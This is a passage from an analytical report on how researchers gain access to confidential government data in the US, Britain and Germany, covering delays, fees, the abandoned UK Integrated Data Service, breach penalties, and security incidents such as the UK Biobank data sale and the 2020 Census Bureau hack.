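Much of the wait comes from running the stages one after another. If the background investigation ran during the review of the economist's proposal instead of afterward, it would probably finish before the decision, and she would get access three to four months sooner.

The bureau would then investigate some people whose projects it later rejected. Madray's *The Standard Application Process* reports that, by September 2024, agencies had approved 76% of the applications they had decided. At that rate, about a quarter of the investigations would be wasted, and the extra cases could lengthen the queue for everyone else.

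Under the present rules, a researcher waiting for access can write programs at home and test them on public data. A co-author who already has sworn status from another project could presumably start as soon as the bureau approves the new one.

A researcher who wants to link a list of retrained workers to the bureau's surveys needs both clearance and a signed agreement from every owner of the data. The bureau then holds a meeting to plan the transfer. Once the files arrive, staff typically need about six weeks to make them available. The researcher could probably do much of this while waiting for clearance, unless an owner insists on negotiating the wording of the agreement.

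The last stage overlaps most easily with other work. While the bureau reviews one table, the economist can work on the next, as long as she leaves the submitted files alone. But each new set of results takes another six weeks, so she has to wait again if a journal referee asks for another table after she has finished.

A long stay abroad could also cost her several months, because she would have to apply for her status again when she returned.

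### What the averages leave out

The review clock stops whenever an agency returns an application for changes. If agencies held the economist's proposal for 129 days and she spent six weeks revising it, she would wait 171 days, but the official figure would be 129. Agencies can also ask for extensions of up to six weeks, and sometimes get more.

In the portal's first year, agencies took an average of 55 days to approve an application and 111 to reject one, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2023* (2024). These averages leave out 272 of the 529 applications, which had no decision yet. The approval rate fell from 89% in July 2023 to 69% in April 2024, probably because rejections took longer and so were rare in the early figures.

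Progress differed greatly between agencies. These five received most of the applications:

| Agency | Applications in the first year | Decided by December 8, 2023 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| National Center for Education Statistics | 106 | 55 | 51 |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 73 | 34 | 39 |
| Statistics of Income Division (tax data) | 114 | 44 | 70 |
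| Census Bureau | 78 | 27 | 51 |

Some of the undecided applications had only just arrived, and others were back with the applicants for changes. The tax division accepts applications only in June, so all of its undecided applications had been in the system for more than five months, and these reasons can't fully explain its backlog. NCSES reports that the division had trouble moving to the new process and asked for an extension on every application. Many of the Census Bureau's files need approval from outside bodies, which have no deadline for giving it.

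Single-agency reviews took an average of 75 days over the portal's first three years. NCSES describes this as complying with the 84-day limit, but the limit applies to each application. With the average this close to 84 days, a fair number of reviews probably exceeded the limit.

Single-agency reviews seem to have become faster, averaging 53 days in 2025. This may be partly because the tax division, which had been slow in 2023, took no new applications in 2025. Reviews by several agencies seem to have become slower, taking 129 days in 2025 compared with 115 over all three years.

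### Staff losses and the 2025 shutdown

In 2025, four of the 16 agencies stopped accepting or reviewing some or all of their applications. The National Center for Education Statistics paused its reviews in March because it was short of staff, though it still checked results for some existing projects. In June the Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality, also short of staff, stopped reviewing new applications for data from its national survey on drug use. It expected to resume in mid-January 2026.

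In July, citing limited resources, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six datasets. Those six attract about 80% of its applications, so most new applicants weren't affected. But the bureau cancelled pending and running projects that used the other datasets, except for running projects on a file of fatal workplace injuries, which it allowed to continue through June 2026.

The tax division approved researchers from its 2024 round, but a hiring freeze then stopped it from bringing them in. They had applied in June 2024, and NCSES still listed their projects as on hold in January 2026, 19 months later. The division took no applications in 2025 because more approvals would only have lengthened the queue. The averages exclude this wait because they only cover the time up to an agency's decision.

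The agencies received 317 applications in 2025, compared with about 437 a year in earlier years. The pauses explain at least part of the fall, so the drop isn't good evidence that researchers lost interest.

The federal government then shut down for 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, according to Minnesota Compass' *Disappearing data, dismantled systems*. The Census Bureau is among the agencies that suspend routine reporting during shutdowns, according to USAFacts' *What happens to data during a government shutdown?*. The FSRDCs and home access close when the bureau does, so researchers with active projects presumably lost about six weeks.

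Staff losses also affected efforts to improve the system, because several agencies had trouble staffing the groups that oversee the portal. In January 2025, the National Science Foundation, which includes NCSES, paused its communications with the public, which stopped the portal's webinars, listening sessions, and tests with users outside the government. The portal was being redesigned that year, when learning what applicants found difficult would have been especially useful.

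The Data Foundation's *2025-in-Review* (2025), which draws partly on confidential reports about federal data work, describes the changes across agencies as "increasing and compounding". One understaffed agency can delay a project that needs approval from several, even if the others are ready.

### Fewer stages in Britain and Germany

British researchers save time because they can apply for personal and project approval at the same time, and for later projects they usually need only project approval. But a slow government department can delay a project however quickly ONS works.

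FDZ users do not undergo a background investigation. An on-site visit requires two weeks' notice. Preliminary results from JoSuA, the remote execution system, usually arrive within minutes or hours, while numerical results from an FSRDC take about six weeks.

The FDZ at the IAB also has limited staff time. It tells users to check its manuals before writing for help so that it can serve everyone within a reasonable time.

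### Why access is slow

Review times depend most clearly on how many organisations must approve a project. In 2025, reviews by several agencies took more than twice as long as reviews by one. Projects that combine data from several agencies may also be more complicated, so the extra approvals may not account for the whole difference.

Staff shortages caused the most severe delays because they led some agencies to pause work on applications and make no decisions during that time. The number of applications seems a less likely cause. Even before the pauses, the 16 agencies together received only eight or nine a week, although several specialists must read each one.

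The law explains why many of the stages exist, including the oath and the tax authority's review, but it explains less about how long they take. The agencies all worked under the same review deadlines in 2023, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics had decided 84% of its applications by December and the Census Bureau only 35%. Some of that gap reflects agreements with outside data owners, which the Census Bureau can't ignore.

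Weak applications also delay access, but most of this delay is missing from the statistics because they exclude time spent on revisions. The U.S. Census Bureau says that help from an FSRDC administrator greatly reduces the need for revisions. Elsewhere, applicants may have nobody to ask. In *Data Concierge Model Report*, Berning, Brohinsky and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with agencies and data users and found few services that help people through a confidential data request. Typically, only experienced researchers with direct contacts at an agency succeeded. They proposed a central service with staff who would guide applicants and refer them to experts. This might save the most time for new applicants.

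### What the common portal changed

Before the agencies shared an application portal, a researcher who wanted data from five of them had to complete five applications on five websites, according to Nextgov's *16 Agencies Create One Confidential Data Process to Rule Them All* (2023). The Census Bureau launched a pilot in December 2019 for the agencies in the FSRDC network, and the full application opened to all 16 agencies in December 2022. Researchers now fill in one form, and the agencies have common deadlines and publish their review times. The published averages begin with the full launch, so they don't show whether the portal made reviews faster.

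If a researcher appeals a refusal, the agency has eight weeks to respond, according to an NCSES webinar. She can send new information to answer the agency's concerns but can't revise the original application. She can't appeal a refusal that rests on a legal rule, such as a citizenship requirement. An appeal could be faster than a new application if the reviewers misunderstood something, but it won't help if the research design needs to change.

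Garnier (2026) explains in *One Front Door, Years in the Making* that the replacement portal, which opened in June 2026, has the same catalogue, agencies and application as the old one. It may be easier to use, but it doesn't remove any approvals, and the move held up decisions for about three weeks.

Neither version has done much about clearances, which agencies handle separately after they approve a project. In its report for 2023, NCSES wrote that agencies didn't accept one another's security training or checks. A researcher using data from several agencies might therefore have to take nearly identical courses and submit the same personal details more than once.

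The report proposed a "researcher passport", a standard clearance that several agencies would accept. It rated this harder to achieve than shared training, because agencies would have to exchange sensitive information about applicants and because the agencies' parent departments often control the rules. Two years later, NCSES still listed combining the training requirements as a goal for 2026 and beyond. Agencies were also discussing whether to centralise application reviews, clearances and checks of results.

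A researcher passport could spare experienced researchers a second clearance when they move to another agency's data, but a first-time applicant such as the economist would still have to wait for hers.

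## What access costs and who pays

According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, last revised in November 2025, the bureau recovers some of its costs from the host institution, which can pass them on to researchers. The bureau does not charge researchers directly. As a result, one economist may pay nothing to use the Longitudinal Business Database, while a colleague from another university pays for a seat in the same room.

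The costs of preparing the room, keeping it open, supporting each project and providing a seat often fall on different organisations. A low user fee therefore doesn't mean that access is cheap to provide.

### What an American host pays

In its 2017 guidelines, the bureau estimates that preparing the room costs the host from a few hundred dollars to "many thousands", depending on the site. Once the centre is open, the host covers rent, utilities, a network service fee, an executive director and the administrator. The director is typically a professor whom the university releases from other duties instead of paying extra. A host must show that it can pay its share for at least three years.

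The Census Bureau also published an itemised estimate of what a host would pay it over the first five years:

| Payment to the bureau over five years | Full centre | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Review of results | $84,000 | $60,000 |
| Infrastructure | $150,000 | – |
| Branch fee | – | $100,000 |
| Supervision and travel | – | $42,000 |
| Administrator, if a half-time student intern | $221,937 | $221,937 |
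| Administrator, if a full-time employee | $666,020 | $666,020 |
| Total with an intern | $455,937 | $423,937 |
| Total with a full-time employee | $900,020 | $868,020 |

A full centre costs between $91,000 and $180,000 a year, excluding construction, rent and the director's time. The largest item is the administrator. In the first year, a full-time administrator would earn $72,168, but the host would pay $125,663 because the bureau adds overheads. These figures use the federal pay scale for areas without a special local rate, so a centre in New York or San Francisco would pay more.

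The total for an intern leaves out some of the university's costs. The bureau expects the university to make the intern as well off as a research or teaching assistant, which usually means paying for tuition and health insurance. At Cornell these cost about $22,750 a year in 2013, or nearly $114,000 over five years, which would use up about a quarter of the saving from hiring an intern. The University of Maryland, however, said it would have funded these students anyway.

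A branch with its own administrator would save only $32,000 over five years. The larger saving comes from sharing the main centre's administrator, which only nearby branches can do. A branch also has to replace its own security equipment, terminals and monitors, at roughly $50,000 every five years. Another reason to build branches, according to the Kansas City Fed, is that researchers spend less on travelling to the main centre.

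In its 1998 invitation to host institutions, the bureau put the full running cost of a centre at $250,000 a year. That included space, software, equipment and support from headquarters, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2017 estimate. The 1998 figure may be a better guide to what a centre costs everyone involved, though prices have risen a great deal since.

### Grants and seat fees

The National Science Foundation offered new centres up to $100,000 a year for three years. The Census Bureau still quoted that limit in 2017, although inflation had cut its value by about a third since 1998.

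A host couldn't use the grant to pay the bureau's bill. The bureau explains that the foundation can't legally give its money to another federal agency, because Congress decides how much each agency gets. The host therefore had to pay the administrator's salary from other funds, even in the first three years. It could presumably spend the grant on the room and other local costs.

After that, a centre has to finance itself. To cover the higher of the two estimates with 15 projects, it would have to charge each about $12,000 a year, excluding rent. New centres typically start with few projects, so the cost per project is highest at the beginning.

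Few researchers could pay that without a grant, and the bureau wants fees to be reasonable. Hosts have therefore found other ways to share the cost. Some charge only outside researchers, while others charge everyone except graduate students. Universities can also form a consortium, in which each member pays towards the centre and gets a quota of free access.

How much a researcher pays for access depends heavily on her employer. If her university belongs to a consortium and has already paid for its share of the secure room, her project costs it little extra. A researcher from outside the consortium may have to pay the whole fee from her own grant, although the room's host can waive it.

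### What agencies charge for their data

Some agencies that supply data through the FSRDCs also charge researchers. The Census Bureau's project office bills these agencies for the infrastructure and support their projects use, and the agencies pass part of the cost on to researchers.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, charges each project a flat yearly fee:

| US fiscal year | First year of a project | Each later year |
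|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7,529 | $1,915 |
| 2025 | $7,546 | $1,953 |
| 2026 | $7,644 | $1,992 |
| 2027 | $7,744 | $2,032 |

BEA listed the fees for 2025 onwards as expected amounts and said they could change. The first year costs more because it covers contracting and background investigations. BEA charges per project, so co-authors can share the fee. It collects the fee when it approves the project, but the paid year begins only when the researchers have met all the requirements for access.

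The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) charges according to how much data a project needs. Its *Fees and Invoicing* lists a minimum of $3,000 for up to six years of data, plus $750 for every two further years, so twenty years of an annual survey would cost $8,250. A researcher who needs only one year of a survey that NCHS releases in five-year blocks has to request and pay for the whole block.

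The NCHS fee covers three years and two changes to the proposal. Each further change costs $750, and renewing the project costs $1,500. The Census Bureau sets an additional $1,800 fee for anyone who needs Special Sworn Status to work in an FSRDC. NCHS gives students no discount.

NCHS also charges $300 for each day or part of a day that a researcher spends in its own research rooms. In its example of a typical project, a researcher visits for five days in the first year, three in the second and two in the third. She pays $6,750 in total: $3,000 for the ten days, $3,000 for the data and $750 for a third change to her proposal.

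Ten days in three years is very little time for a project that involves exploring unfamiliar records. A daily fee encourages researchers to arrive with finished programs, which keeps seats free for others, but it also makes following up a strange result expensive. NCHS says that even with these charges, it often doesn't recover its full costs.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics doesn't charge for its data, but users may have to pay for sworn status and a seat.

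### A budget for one project

Suppose the economist wants to know whether factories owned by multinational companies close sooner than others. She adds BEA data on those companies to her Census Bureau data and starts a three-year project in fiscal year 2027. Her university belongs to the centre's consortium, so she pays no seat fee.

Her colleague may also want the bureau to link his state agency's list of retrained workers to its own surveys. The second column assumes this costs $25,000, which is an illustrative amount, not a published price. Preparing an outside file takes a good deal of specialist work and could easily cost more than using data the bureau already holds.

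| | Without linkage | With one linked file |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau data | $0 | $0 |
| BEA data, first year | $7,744 | $7,744 |
| BEA data, second and third years | About $4,200 | About $4,200 |
| Linking the file | – | $25,000 (assumed) |
| Total | About $11,900 | About $36,900 |

The figure for the later years assumes that BEA's fee keeps rising by about 2% a year. Without the BEA data, the first total would be zero.

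A seat fee could matter more than either. If the centre charged the NCHS rate of $300 a day and the economist came twice a week for 40 weeks a year, she would pay $24,000 a year, or $72,000 over the three-year project. FSRDCs set their own fees and may charge much less, so anyone planning a project should ask the centre about its fee before applying for a grant.

These totals exclude researchers' salaries. If a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract waits nine months for access, her salary during the wait may be her university's largest cost.

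### Public funding in Britain and Germany

In Britain, much of the money comes from public research funds. ADR UK has directly paid for the development and expansion of the SRS since 2018. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body, funds ADR UK and has reinvested £168 million in its programme across the country.

Part of this support appears in the UK Statistics Authority's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026), which lists a £6.57 million grant from the Economic and Social Research Council for administrative data research. The SRS presumably received some of that, but the grant covers more than the SRS.

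Staffing the SRS costs roughly £4.1 million a year, or £2,700 for each of the roughly 1,500 active researchers. This estimate is based on the equivalent of 66 full-time ONS staff working on the SRS in July 2025, and on the Authority's average cost per employee of about £62,000 in 2025/26. The full cost of the service is higher, because the estimate leaves out computers, software and buildings. Staff costs may also be higher, because the average includes the Authority's survey interviewers, who may earn less than the specialists who run the SRS.

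With central funding, a British university doesn't have to commit to years of payments before its researchers can start. But the whole service then depends on decisions by ONS and a few public funders.

As part of a federal agency, the FDZ presumably uses public money for the servers in Nuremberg and the staff who prepare the data. The institutions that host its other sites generally supply a room and someone to supervise it. Hosting a site can be a much smaller commitment than hosting an FSRDC, especially where the institution already has a secure room for other data, as GESIS does.

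For hosts that need a supervisor on site whenever they are open, the supervisor's time is probably the main continuing cost. A Federal Statistical Research Data Center (FSRDC) pays more for locks, cameras and alarms, but it doesn't have to pay anyone to sit with researchers at night.

### Britain's attempt to replace the SRS

In 2020 ONS began the Integrated Data Programme, which was meant to give government analysts and outside researchers linked data from many departments on one cloud platform. The platform, the Integrated Data Service, was also supposed to replace the SRS. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Programme Delivery*, a chapter of Sir Robert Devereux's 2025 review of ONS, the case for funding it rested partly on an urgent need to replace the SRS.

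The timetable for moving users to the new platform changed several times. In July 2023, ONS gave them more time to move and promised more analysis software on the platform, according to ADR UK's *ONS releases important update about the transition from the ONS Secure Research* (2023).

In March 2024, ONS set firm dates for moving projects from the Secure Research Service (SRS) to a new platform, according to ADR UK's *ONS Secure Research Service announces dates for the transition* (2024). The SRS would take no new projects after September 30, 2024, and ONS expected to transfer all the data by then. Projects that would not finish by March 2026 would have to move while the work was under way. ONS was also preparing a version of Stata for the new platform with most of the functions SRS users knew.

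The programme's board withdrew the dates after about three months, following a June 2024 review by ONS of whether the new platform could meet SRS users' needs. ONS's *An important update about the transition from the SRS to the IDS* told users that the SRS would go on accepting projects and that ONS would set a new closing date only once the replacement was ready. ONS still aimed to move fully to the IDS.

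ONS gave up that goal in July 2025. Its *Important update on the future of the Secure Research Service (SRS)* said that ONS would run the SRS "indefinitely" and accept no more external applications for the new service. The new service's website had closed by October.

### What the programme cost

ONS had spent £223.7 million on the programme by the end of March 2025, according to ONS's *FOI reference* 2025-2919, an answer to a freedom of information request:

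| Financial year | Budget | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | £20.0 million | £15.5 million |
| 2021/22 | £42.4 million | £38.8 million |
| 2022/23 | £62.3 million | £56.0 million |
| 2023/24 | £60.8 million | £59.0 million |
| 2024/25 | £55.3 million | £54.4 million |
| Total | £240.8 million | £223.7 million |

The figure for the last year included in the total was unaudited when ONS released it, and the total excludes any spending in 2025/26, the programme's final year.

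By July 2025 the platform had hosted 205 analysts. Of these, 105 worked for ONS and 80 for other government departments. Only 20 were researchers from outside government, the group the SRS mainly exists to serve.

Spending came to about £1.1 million per user, but that overstates the cost of access. Sir Ian Diamond, then the National Statistician, told the House of Lords in an April 2025 letter that most of the money had gone into infrastructure that ONS also used for other work (Parallel Parliament, *Office for National Statistics*, 2025). He estimated that the finished service would cost about £4,645 per user per year between 2026/27 and 2028/29, including support, software licences and running the platform.

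That running cost would have been quite reasonable. It is higher than the estimated £2,700 for each SRS researcher, though that estimate covers only staff. But ONS first had to build the platform and then attract enough users to justify the investment.

The Treasury had reserved £178 million for the Integrated Data Service over three years, but Devereux confirms that ONS spent substantial sums from this on general technology and data, with the Treasury's permission. ONS therefore didn't lose the whole £223.7 million when it closed the service to researchers. This also makes it hard to work out how much researcher access cost.

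### Why ONS changed its mind

The notice of July 2025 gave no reason for keeping the SRS, but other official accounts do.

One reason is that the programme struggled to get data. In March 2024, the month ONS announced the closing dates, the programme had a red rating, the worst possible, from the government's major projects authority. Diamond attributed this mainly to the difficulty of getting data owners' permission for analysis. A year later the rating was still red. The authority's successor, quoted in The Register's *UK.gov to ditch data sharing project*, cited too little progress on sharing data between departments and few examples of completed analysis. It also cited the lack of a replacement programme director and uncertainty about how the service would fit with the National Data Library, another government plan for sharing data.

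A department that has agreed to share records through one secure environment may still want to examine a new one before moving them there, a permission problem that better software couldn't solve. Some of the people Devereux interviewed also thought the programme had initially been "high handed", demanding data and playing down other departments' worries about security.

In January 2025, ONS published project data showing a whole-life cost of £525 million for the programme and a cut in its forecast benefits from £1,814 million to £1,348 million. The lower forecast was still more than twice the cost, but Devereux, looking at what the programme had achieved so far, found a "very low" ratio of benefits to costs and little use by government analysts outside ONS.

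He did credit it with some valuable work, such as enabling ONS to study how different kinds of surgery affect whether patients return to work. The supply of data also improved late in the programme. By March 2026 ONS had delivered 60 of the 61 priority datasets due that year, according to the UK Statistics Authority, but had prepared only 36 of the 82 datasets on the platform for linking.

By then users had lost confidence in some of ONS's main economic statistics, and Devereux had blamed most of the well-known faults on ONS's own performance. The Authority's accounts describe the programme as lower-priority work that ONS ended so it could improve critical statistics. ONS says that closing it and cutting back other analysis freed about 150 skilled staff to do this.

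According to a transcript on Beyond the Vote, Catherine Little, who heads the Cabinet Office's civil service staff, similarly told a Commons committee that the government had cancelled the service after a review, partly because it hadn't delivered the expected benefits.

ONS kept postponing the move because it had difficulty getting data and meeting SRS users' needs. It stopped trying in 2025, probably because of the crisis in its economic statistics. Until then it was paying for two services at once, and it couldn't save money by closing the old one because most researchers still depended on it.

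ONS has kept the platform. According to its 2025/26 accounts, the platform is an unfinished asset on which ONS has spent £12.8 million, and it is now intended to support ONS's own statistics instead of giving outsiders access. When an MP asked how much of the value the government could recover, Little said that officials were still working it out, though she expected the National Data Library to reuse some of the datasets and other work.

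## The security record and what it can prove

Locked rooms, background checks and reviews of results are slow and expensive, but agencies defend them as necessary for confidentiality. Four quite different things can go wrong, and a good record on one is little evidence about the rest. The absence of leaks therefore does not prove that the system works, although an agency can offer it as proof.

| Failure | Example | Who would have to notice |
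|---|---|---|
| A researcher breaks the rules | The economist e-mails an unreviewed estimate to a friend | Staff, a colleague or the researcher herself |
| An approved result reveals someone | A shipyard's rival uses a published table to work out how many people the shipyard employs | Someone who tries to work backwards from the table |
| Outsiders break in | A criminal takes over the servers that staff use to log in | The agency's computer security team |
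| The government uses the records for another purpose | Officials search census answers for particular people | Staff, courts or journalists |

### What counts as a breach

The Census Bureau defines a breach as accessing, inspecting or releasing legally confidential information without authorisation. A researcher who looks up her neighbour's tax record has therefore committed a breach even if she tells nobody.

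The bureau's procedure for FSRDC researchers dates from December 2020, and it applies as soon as anyone suspects a breach. If the information could identify a person, whoever suspects the breach must alert the bureau's computer incident team within an hour. For other confidential information, the researcher must tell a manager within one business day.

Staff then investigate what kind of data got out, whether the researcher acted deliberately and whether she reported the breach herself. If the data don't identify people, staff also ask whether the bureau would have approved a request to release them. If the researcher denies the breach, the head of the division that runs the centres must consult the executive director of a centre that wasn't involved. The researcher can also submit a written statement.

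The penalty depends mainly on whether the release would have passed review:

| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| First unapproved release of a result that would have passed | Suspension for as long as the FSRDC director decides, and a warning letter with a copy to her department chair or dean |
| Second | A one-year ban on applying for new projects, starting when her current project ends, and a letter to the head of her university |
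| Third | Immediate suspension of her sworn status and a lifetime ban |
| Any release that breaks confidentiality law or an agreement with a data supplier | Immediate suspension of her sworn status, then further penalties up to a lifetime ban and referral for prosecution |

A court can impose a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

Suppose the economist tells a conference that closures cut nearby employment by 4%, and the bureau hasn't yet cleared the figure. She temporarily loses her access, even if the figure would have passed. If she mentions that a particular shipyard is in her sample, she loses her sworn status at once. The penalty for uncleared figures applies even to harmless ones because she can't judge whether a figure is harmless. That can depend on what the bureau has already released from similar samples.

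### Reasons to report a breach, or to keep quiet

After a confirmed breach, the centre has to review its own procedures. The bureau may close the room, temporarily or permanently, if there are two or more breaches within 12 months.

This gives the host university a strong reason to take the rules seriously, since it may have committed to years of payments. It also gives everyone who uses the room a reason not to report a second breach. A researcher who overhears a colleague discussing an uncleared result could lose her own project if she tells the administrator.

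If a researcher's first unapproved release was accidental and she reports it, the bureau may decide not to write to her dean, but the procedure still calls for a suspension. So someone who realises afterwards that she has e-mailed an uncleared number may well not report it, assuming that nobody will find out.

The handbook gives no figures for how often the bureau has suspended a researcher or closed a room. The handbook is good evidence that the bureau treats breaches seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Publicising penalties might deter more people and would let outsiders check whether a bureau enforces its rules.

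Breach figures from different countries would be hard to compare in any case. An American researcher who works in the secure room can take an uncleared number out only in her head or on paper, while a German researcher can breach her contract just by forwarding a preliminary result from JoSuA. If the FDZ reported more breaches than the Census Bureau, the reason might be that its rules are easier to break by accident, or that such breaches are easier to trace.

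### When the agency approved the result

The penalties for releasing results apply only to releases without approval. If the economist follows every rule and a disclosure officer clears a table that turns out to reveal the shipyard's workforce, she has done nothing wrong. A count of researchers' offences would not include this disclosure, although it could harm the shipyard more than an average released without approval.

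It is also the hardest failure to notice, because a rival who works out the shipyard's figures has no reason to tell the Census Bureau, and the shipyard may never learn how the rival did it. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no rival has done so.

The bureau could learn more by attacking its own releases, as its researchers did with the tables from the 2010 census. For the FSRDCs, a team would have to collect the papers from hundreds of projects, find tables based on overlapping samples, and see what it could work out by subtracting one from another. The bureau is better placed to do this than outsiders because it can check its guesses against the original records. If a serious attempt failed, that would be much better evidence of security than the absence of reported breaches.

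### How UK Biobank's data left its control

UK Biobank is a charity that gives researchers around the world access to health data on 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026 it discovered that someone had offered some of these data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026) reports that the data minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament the listings involved information on all 500,000 people.

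The data didn't include names, addresses or health service numbers. But Jefferson and Smith warn in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (2026) that such records could still identify people, especially when combined with other data.

Nobody had hacked UK Biobank. Murray said that three Chinese research institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. In June, a report by the charity's oversight committee gave a more exact account (UK Biobank, 2026). In one case, a postgraduate not registered with UK Biobank had used a colleague's login to export data and list them for sale. This person had no right to log in, though the institution may have had a right to use the data. The committee's chair called the listing a serious breach of the agreement with the institutions.

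UK Biobank data had appeared online before the sale listings. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* explains that UK Biobank allowed approved researchers to download datasets to their own systems, and that a small number of them unintentionally included parts of the data when they published their analysis code. The Guardian reported these exposures about a month before the listings.

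The foundation does not attribute the accidental uploads or the sale to malicious intent. That is reasonable for the uploads but less so for the sale, which required someone to write an advertisement. The foundation last updated its article in April, before the oversight committee described the borrowed login.

UK Biobank had built a controlled platform for analysis but hadn't fully introduced checks on what people took out of it. Jefferson and Smith write that UK Biobank relied more on contracts than on technical controls, citing its scale and the technical complexity of checking. Most secure environments for health data review files before release. In Five Safes terms, UK Biobank had a fairly safe setting but lacked safe outputs.

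The same theft would have been much harder in a locked room such as an FSRDC, where the postgraduate would have needed a badge as well as a password, and staff approval to export a file.

A borrowed login is more dangerous when researchers can connect from home. But researchers still can't take out a file without a review, a control that UK Biobank lacked. Statistics Sweden lets users export their own results, so, like UK Biobank, it relies partly on trusting them.

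### Closing the gap

After the listings appeared, UK Biobank revoked the three institutions' access and paused access for everyone else. It also referred itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, according to Murray's *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data*.

In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank said it planned to limit the size of files that researchers could take off its platform and to monitor exports daily. It was also developing an automated system to stop participants' data from leaving.

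A size limit stops someone from taking the whole database in one file, but a small file can still hold a lot. One yes-or-no answer for each of 500,000 people, such as whether they have ever had a particular illness, takes up about 63 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A thief could also split a larger file into pieces and take them out over time. Daily monitoring might catch this, though possibly only after some pieces had left.

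Checking every file by hand would be safer, but UK Biobank serves researchers all over the world and would need a large staff to do it. Other secure data environments also lack a good automated method. According to Jefferson and Smith, a DARE UK survey found that the vast majority of those in Britain still check results manually.

Jefferson and Smith count about 100 secure environments for health data in the UK, with no mandatory standards. They recommend independent accreditation, which the UK Statistics Authority already provides for environments under the Digital Economy Act. Jefferson directs DARE UK, which develops such environments, so she has an interest in the recommendation. Accreditation would still address the actual weakness, because an accreditor could have required UK Biobank to have export checks in place before it let researchers in.

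UK Biobank's platform lacked a standard control before the incident, so supporters of secure environments could fairly argue that it shouldn't count against them. But people who counted the platform as a secure environment before April can't exclude it afterwards just because it failed. Anyone who claims that secure environments have a clean record needs to have defined "secure environment" before looking at the incidents.

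### The attack of January 2020

On January 11, 2020, an unknown attacker began using a publicly available tool to break into the servers that Census Bureau staff used for remote work. The bureau had missed several chances to prevent the attack, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Census Bureau's Mishandling of a January 2020 Cybersecurity Incident* (2021).

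| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 17, 2019 | The servers' vendor publishes the flaw and a way to guard against it |
| December 31 | The government's standards institute rates the flaw as critical |
| January 2 and 9, 2020 | A member of the bureau's incident team attends meetings about the flaw, where everyone receives a link to the fix |
| January 11 | The attack begins |
| January 13 | The bureau's firewalls block the servers from contacting the attacker |
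| January 28 | The bureau realises that someone has compromised the servers |
| February 5 | The bureau confirms this to the Commerce Department |

The incident team didn't arrange the fix with the staff who ran the servers until after the attack. The bureau's regular scans could also have found the flaw, but these servers weren't on the list to be scanned. The scanning team needed login details for the servers and hadn't arranged with the staff to get them.

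The attacker compromised all of the servers and created new user accounts on them, but couldn't install a back door for later use. The bureau had divided its network into sections, and its firewalls stopped the servers from communicating with the attacker's computers. The bureau owned software that could have raised an alarm about this traffic, but used it only to investigate past incidents, so the firewalls had been blocking the attacker for two weeks before anyone at the bureau understood why.

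BleepingComputer's *US Census Bureau hacked in January 2020 using Citrix exploit* quotes the bureau as saying there were no signs that the attacker had compromised its data on the public. The blocked connections support this. However, the inspector general also found that the bureau hadn't kept enough system logs, which hindered the investigation and makes the absence of signs weaker evidence.

The servers gave the bureau's own staff access to its production, development and laboratory networks so, as far as the inspector general's report shows, this wasn't an attack on the FSRDCs. But the FSRDCs' virtual desktop also runs on Citrix software, and researchers' files are on servers the same agency has to protect. An attacker who got in through a flaw in the software wouldn't have to get past the walls, the badge reader or the cameras.

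The bureau agreed with all nine of the inspector general's recommendations, and during the audit it showed that its monitoring software now sent automatic alerts. It had not held a meeting to discuss what went wrong. One member of the response team said they had been too busy answering outside requests for data.

### The simulated attack

The inspector general then hired a "red team", security specialists who pose as attackers, to test the bureau. The team gained control of a domain administrator account, which typically has wide powers over the users and computers on a network, and the bureau didn't notice. It also found hiring forms with employees' names, home addresses and Social Security numbers in a shared folder. It simulated copying the forms out of the network without setting off an alert, and it sent fake e-mails from a Census Bureau address. It identified 11 weaknesses in all.

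The bureau disputed the inspector general's description, though it had formally agreed with all the findings. In The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*, a spokesperson said that the team had failed to get in on its own and that the bureau had then given it special internal access.

Both accounts could be true. The bureau may have let the team in, and the team may then have gained powers that nobody had given it. In that case, the test is poor evidence about how hard it is to break in from outside, but better evidence about what could happen if a criminal infected one employee's computer or an employee turned dishonest.

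The test showed that someone could have taken confidential information from the bureau's network without setting off an alarm, so the lack of an alarm elsewhere on the network is weak evidence that nothing has gone missing. The Record's account mentions employees' records but no census answers, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could have reached the files researchers use.

### When the government itself wants the records

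The controls in a research room protect the records from misuse by researchers but not by the agency's own leaders, who write the rules and decide who may see the files. The main barrier to misuse by leaders is the law. Title 13 limits census answers to statistical purposes and forbids the Census Bureau to give identifiable ones to other agencies, including the police.

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut costs, tried to gather data from across the government. OPB's *DOGE's data efforts threaten future U.S. data, experts warn* (2025) reports that plaintiffs in several lawsuits accused officials of violating data privacy protections. These accusations don't establish that DOGE accessed census records. Bates, a former Census Bureau employee, told the reporter that she could see why unauthorised access to federal data would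 increase public concern. In a 2018 survey, 28% of people were already very or extremely worried that the bureau wouldn't keep their 2020 census answers confidential.

In a February letter, House Oversight Democrats (2026) said it was clear that the Department of Homeland Security intended to illegally obtain sensitive information from individual agencies. This is an accusation by political opponents about the department's intentions and shouldn't count as a documented breach.

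The U.S. Census Bureau's own report, *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (August 2026), provides much firmer evidence of a new use for the bureau's records. An anonymous team linked a commercial file of American voters to federal records, including immigration data. The team counted over 24,000 people who it said had voted in 2020 without being citizens, and identified more than 128 million voters as citizens.

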